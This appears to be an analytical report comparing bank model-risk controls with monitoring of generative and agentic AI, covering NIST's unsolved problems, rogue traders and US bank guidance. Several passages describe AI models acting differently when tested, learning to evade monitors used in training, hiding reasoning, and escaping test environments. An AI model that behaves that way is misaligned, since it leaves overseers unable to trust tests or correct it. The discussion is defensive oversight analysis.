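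Anthropic has since built a hard control for a related problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping a test by mistake wastes only some computing time, so the threshold can be low. The software still has to cover every test, and the missing transcripts came from a failure to keep track of that coverage.

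### What NIST lists as unsolved

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records what practitioners found difficult, but doesn't measure how often each difficulty causes a failure. The workshops also took place before nearly all of the incidents above.

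Many of the complaints are basic. Participants said that it is often unclear what to monitor, that there are no standards to monitor against, and that nobody knows what the plan is when a monitor finds something odd. The European Central Bank found this last problem at some banks too.

Bank practices would help with some of the items on the list.

| Unsolved, according to Rao and colleagues | Bank practice that might help | What it would leave unsolved |
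|---|---|---|
| Logging across many separate systems | Completeness checks against the original records | Whether the monitor judges correctly what it receives |
| No plan for when a monitor finds an anomaly | Limits that stop the activity automatically | Which actions to block |
| Uncertain and variable results | A second measure with its own data | Mistakes that both measures share |
| How to balance automated and human review | People check a random sample of cases the monitor passed | Very rare events |
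| Detecting deceptive behaviour | None with good evidence | Nearly all of it |

The first row is the most useful because a company doesn't have to define good behaviour to count its AI systems and check that each one sends its records to a monitor. The published incidents suggest that developers don't yet do this fully. The last row matters most for advanced AI, but banks' experience offers little help with it because their models don't act differently when someone is watching.

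Sampling cases that the monitor passed also raises the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic in 2025. Rao and colleagues list monitoring's own risk to privacy as a barrier. If staff may read only the conversations that users send in, their sample will consist of people annoyed enough to complain, and is unlikely to include users the model flattered. A developer could instead ask a random group of users for permission in advance, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

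NIST also lists how often to monitor as an open question. The product incidents suggest a partial answer, since each began with a change whose date the company knew. A developer could monitor most closely in the days after every change, however minor it seems, and check for drift on a less frequent schedule. It could also record complaints and changes on the same timeline, which might have revealed the connection that Anthropic missed on 29 August 2025.

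Rao and colleagues also describe poor information sharing. Developers often don't know how their customers use a model, incident databases use different criteria, and participants complained that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. Sharing can help, since OpenAI's disclosure came just before Anthropic started looking. Banks already share a database of operational losses, but its financial threshold wouldn't suit AI incidents, because the false police tip cost nobody any money. Developers could instead report every case of a model taking an unauthorised action on someone else's system.

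## Where does the comparison between bank models and advanced AI break down?

Most of the checks that caught faults at banks, or could have, rely on features of ordinary bank models. A credit model produces a number that the bank can later compare with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. It does one job, at a pace people can follow, and gives the same score whether or not anyone is testing it. Generative AI, which writes text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, may have none of these features.

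### A number or four paragraphs

SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, defines a model partly by its output, which must be a quantitative estimate. A bank can average such estimates, backtest them and compare them with another model's. But suppose a customer who has lost their job asks an AI assistant for help and gets four paragraphs. Three are correct, and the fourth promises a payment holiday that the bank doesn't offer. Somebody has to decide whether that answer counts as a failure, and how serious it is.

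Few banks could afford to have people read every answer, so many will probably use another AI model as a grader. Graders also make mistakes. For example, one might miss 10% of seriously wrong answers and flag 5% of good ones.

| Seriously wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 84 |

The number of serious mistakes has doubled, but the flags have risen by only a quarter, an increase that could easily be chance. If staff reread the flagged answers, they would confirm 36 mistakes instead of 18, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to find out what the grader misses.

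Actions are often easier to check than text. When an agent issues a refund, software can compare the amount with the original purchase. Actions are harder to check when each step is acceptable but the sequence isn't. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer files, write summaries and email suppliers. If it emails a supplier a summary of a customer's file, a monitor that checks one step at a time will miss the leak.

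### Outcomes that never arrive

The loan model's forecasts can be tested against outcomes after a year, but an AI assistant's advice may never be. Suppose an assistant advises a customer to pay off a car loan at 6% before a credit card at 22%. The customer may ignore the advice, or follow it and get into trouble for some other reason, and nobody records what would have happened otherwise. An expert can still tell that the advice was bad, but this relies on the expert's judgement rather than an observed outcome, and it will miss whatever the expert doesn't know.

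Banks have the same difficulty with rejected applicants and undetected money launderers, so this difference is one of degree. The difference makes transaction monitoring a better guide to AI than credit scoring. That is discouraging, because faults in transaction monitoring were among the slowest to be discovered.

There may be no historical record of the worst things an AI system might do. A bank can look at earlier recessions to estimate how its loans would fare in another one, but a developer has only tests to judge whether its model would sabotage a power grid.

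### One job or thousands

Under SR 26-2, developers generally begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose, and a bank that extends the model to a new use considers whether it needs more analysis. Extending a credit model to a new product usually takes a project with new data and a committee, but an employee can put a general-purpose AI system to a new use with one sentence. For example, if an employee who has been using the system to summarise complaints asks it which complaints deserve compensation, the bank is now using it as a decision model, and nobody has validated it for that use.

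Having many uses also leaves fewer test cases for each one. If a system with one use passes 5,000 random test cases without a serious failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.06%. If the bank divides the same 5,000 cases among 200 uses, each use gets 25, and passing all 25 shows only that the failure rate for that use is probably below 11%. The bank can test the dangerous uses more heavily if it knows which ones they are.

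A bank can give an AI system much of the fixed purpose that bank models have by approving the system for one use at a time and blocking other uses. Developers can't easily do this, because they sell general-purpose systems and often don't know what their customers do with them.

### Monthly reports and actions in seconds

Monthly reports are frequent enough for a credit model because defaults accumulate slowly. Suppose an agent makes ten payments a minute and, after an update, sends 1% of them to the wrong account. By the time a monthly report arrives, the agent has made 432,000 payments and misdirected 4,320 of them. With an hourly check, it would have made 600 payments and misdirected six.

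Having people approve every payment would be safer still, but expensive. If a careful check takes two minutes, keeping up with one agent would require 20 people. They would soon be tempted to approve everything, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed the 711 warnings.

Of the differences between bank models and advanced AI, speed is the one banks are best prepared for, because they already run fast trading systems. Citigroup's hard blocks worked without anyone having to react, and hard blocks also work for an AI agent if somebody has decided in advance which actions to block. It is easy to define a block on payments above $100,000, but much harder to define one on sentences that might mislead a customer.

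### Systems that may react to the monitor

Every sampling calculation so far has assumed that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If an AI agent does nothing harmful in 10,000 random tests, the usual calculation puts its true rate of harmful behaviour below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But if the agent can tell tests from real work and acts differently in each, those tests provide almost no evidence about how it behaves in real work, and running another 10,000 wouldn't help.

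In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers are therefore losing one of their better sources of evidence about whether models in ordinary use are evading their monitors, though the finding doesn't establish that they are.

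A system can also come to evade a monitor without planning to. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor raises an alert. The number of alerts will probably fall, but the developer can't tell from that alone whether the model behaves better or has learned versions of the bad behaviour that the monitor doesn't detect. In much the same way, JPMorgan's reported risk halved in January 2012 while its positions did not change. A developer can guard against this problem by keeping a second monitor that it never uses in training.

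### Rogue traders

Banks have some experience with people who react to monitoring. Money launderers keep their deposits just below the reporting threshold, but they are outsiders. Rogue traders are a closer match to advanced AI because they work inside the bank, know its controls and supply some of the data.

John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, and hid losses of $691 million until early 2002. Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the OCC, investigated at the parent bank's request and reported that Rusnak had entered fake trades that appeared to offset his real ones. If a trader owns $100 million of yen and enters a fake sale of $90 million, the value-at-risk (VaR) calculation uses a position of $10 million and gives about a tenth of the true risk. The employee who was supposed to check Rusnak's VaR used a spreadsheet that drew on data from Rusnak's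 computer. The exchange rates used to value his trades also came through that computer, because the bank had not wanted to pay about $10,000 for a separate feed.

Before Jérôme Kerviel became a trader at the French bank Société Générale, he had worked in the department that processes its trades, so he understood the checks. He made enormous bets on stock indices and hid them behind fictitious trades, which he cancelled or replaced before anyone had to confirm them. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed the positions in January 2008. Its controls had raised dozens of alerts about his trading. Staff generally asked Kerviel to explain each alert and closed it once he had, without checking his explanation with anyone else.

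A bank may reasonably accept one plausible explanation for an alert, but not dozens from the same trader. Suppose similar traders average five alerts a year. If alerts arrive at random, an ordinary trader would get 15 or more in only about one year in 4,400. A bank that counts alerts by trader would notice someone with that many, even if every explanation sounded reasonable. An AI developer can likewise count alerts by model, across all the copies it is running, instead of closing each alert separately.

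Staff uncovered both frauds when they contacted the other parties to the supposed trades, who knew nothing about the trades. Banks and supervisors later put more weight on checks that a trader can't influence.

| Control | Why it works on a trader | Version for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm trades with the other party | The other party has its own records | Compare the agent's account of its work with logs it can't edit | The logs may be incomplete |
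| Limit gross positions, before any offsets | False offsets don't reduce the total | Limit the number and size of actions, whatever reason the agent gives | Small actions can do harm too |
| Require two weeks' leave in a row | Hidden positions need daily attention | Hand the work to a different model for a while | The other model may have learned the same habits |

These controls depend on enforcement. US supervisors had recommended two-week absences since 1996, but Rusnak traded from home while on holiday. The reforms after 2008 did not end rogue trading either. In 2011 Kweku Adoboli lost UBS about $2.3 billion and hid the risk behind fictitious trades, much as Kerviel had.

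Rogue traders may be easier to guard against than AI systems because a bank knows roughly what a trader wants, usually a bonus or a way to hide an earlier loss. The bank can therefore watch traders most closely when their losses mount and pay smaller bonuses for short-term profits. An AI system's goals, if it has any, may be unclear even to its developer.

Punishment also works differently for traders and AI models. An American court sentenced Rusnak to seven and a half years in prison, and a French court gave Kerviel five years, two of them suspended. Such sentences probably deter some other traders. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect would make a model behave better, have no effect, or encourage it to hide more.

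A developer has one advantage over a bank, because it can run a model through nearly the same situation thousands of times, with and without mention of a monitor. Société Générale couldn't do this with Kerviel. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30 of 1,000 runs when its instructions don't mention monitoring, and in 5 of 1,000 when they do. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the model's behaviour depends on whether it has been told about a monitor. However, a model that detected that it was being tested might follow the rule in both sets of runs.

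### Should bank guidance cover this kind of AI?

The only reason SR 26-2 gives for leaving out generative and agentic AI is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

The differences above partly support the exclusion. If examiners asked for a backtest of a chatbot, banks would produce one, but it might mean very little. Detailed instructions would also go out of date quickly. But much of the guidance doesn't depend on the technology. A bank can list its AI systems, have knowledgeable people challenge them and tell users about their limits, whether the output is a number or an email. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, through large changes in modelling, because most of it was this general. The agencies could have applied those principles to generative AI and left out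 the parts on outcomes analysis.

Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks even if definitive guidance is impractical. Harker (2026), who formerly ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, goes further in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

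The exclusion matters less than this argument suggests, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and examiners have been asking about AI anyway. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations how they used AI in lending and sanctions screening, whether they had "kill switches" and what they would do if a system failed, according to three unnamed sources cited in The Daily Record (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

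These reports rest on anonymous sources and describe questions. Examiners can easily fail to follow up on questions, as the OCC did at JPMorgan in 2011.

### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI, under a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title, which follows an executive order, is misleading. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that a US statute calls artificial intelligence, and for the "promise" and "potential" of that technology, so the term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

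The framework has 16 components, from data governance to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow. An examiner may therefore judge an AI system by what it can do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This approach improves on SR 26-2, which leaves out many systems that follow fixed rules, even if they move money.

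*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows how the framework deals with several of the differences between bank models and AI.

- **Many uses.** Before deployment, a bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it.
- **Speed.** A person may approve an action before it happens, or watch the system with the authority and practical ability to step in. Which of these is appropriate depends partly on the volume of work and on whether the action is reversible.
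- **Constant change.** Some principles for managing models may still be useful, but a bank may need to adapt how often it tests a system and how independent the testers are. The reasons include variable outputs and vendors that update their models continuously.

Under the framework, a bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, including by observing the system in real time. An average can hide the event that matters most. Suppose an agent handles a million payments a month and makes 5,000 small mistakes that cost $10 each, or $50,000 in total. It also sends one payment of $2 million to the wrong account. That mistake costs 40 times as much as all the others combined, but it lowers the agent's accuracy only from 99.5% to 99.4999%.

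A random sample of 1,000 payments would have a 0.1% chance of including the $2 million mistake. The sample is still the right way to estimate the small mistakes. To catch the large one, the bank could hold every payment above $100,000 until a person or a separate system has checked it. This works because the size of a payment is visible in advance. A rare harmful sentence in a chat has no such marker, so the bank would need a grader that reads everything, and the grader would raise false alarms.

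The framework uses "may" throughout and sets no requirements. Banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They will surely read it anyway to learn what an examiner might ask. The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. If regular updates are an adequate response to rapid change here, the agencies could have taken the same approach in April instead of excluding these systems.

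State regulators had moved first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess AI at the banks and other financial firms that states oversee, according to its press release on Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure is by number of banks, and several of the largest, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, have national charters. The guide also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance does not, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). This may help small banks most, because they usually buy their AI and have few specialists to question a vendor.

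Examiners need to be able to act on what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to drop their new limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. The limits are most likely to get in the way when failures are rare. Suppose an examiner finds that nobody monitors an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The bank will probably get through the next ten years without that loss, so the examiner would struggle to show that material harm is likely. The examiner could still make an observation, but the bank would be free to ignore it.
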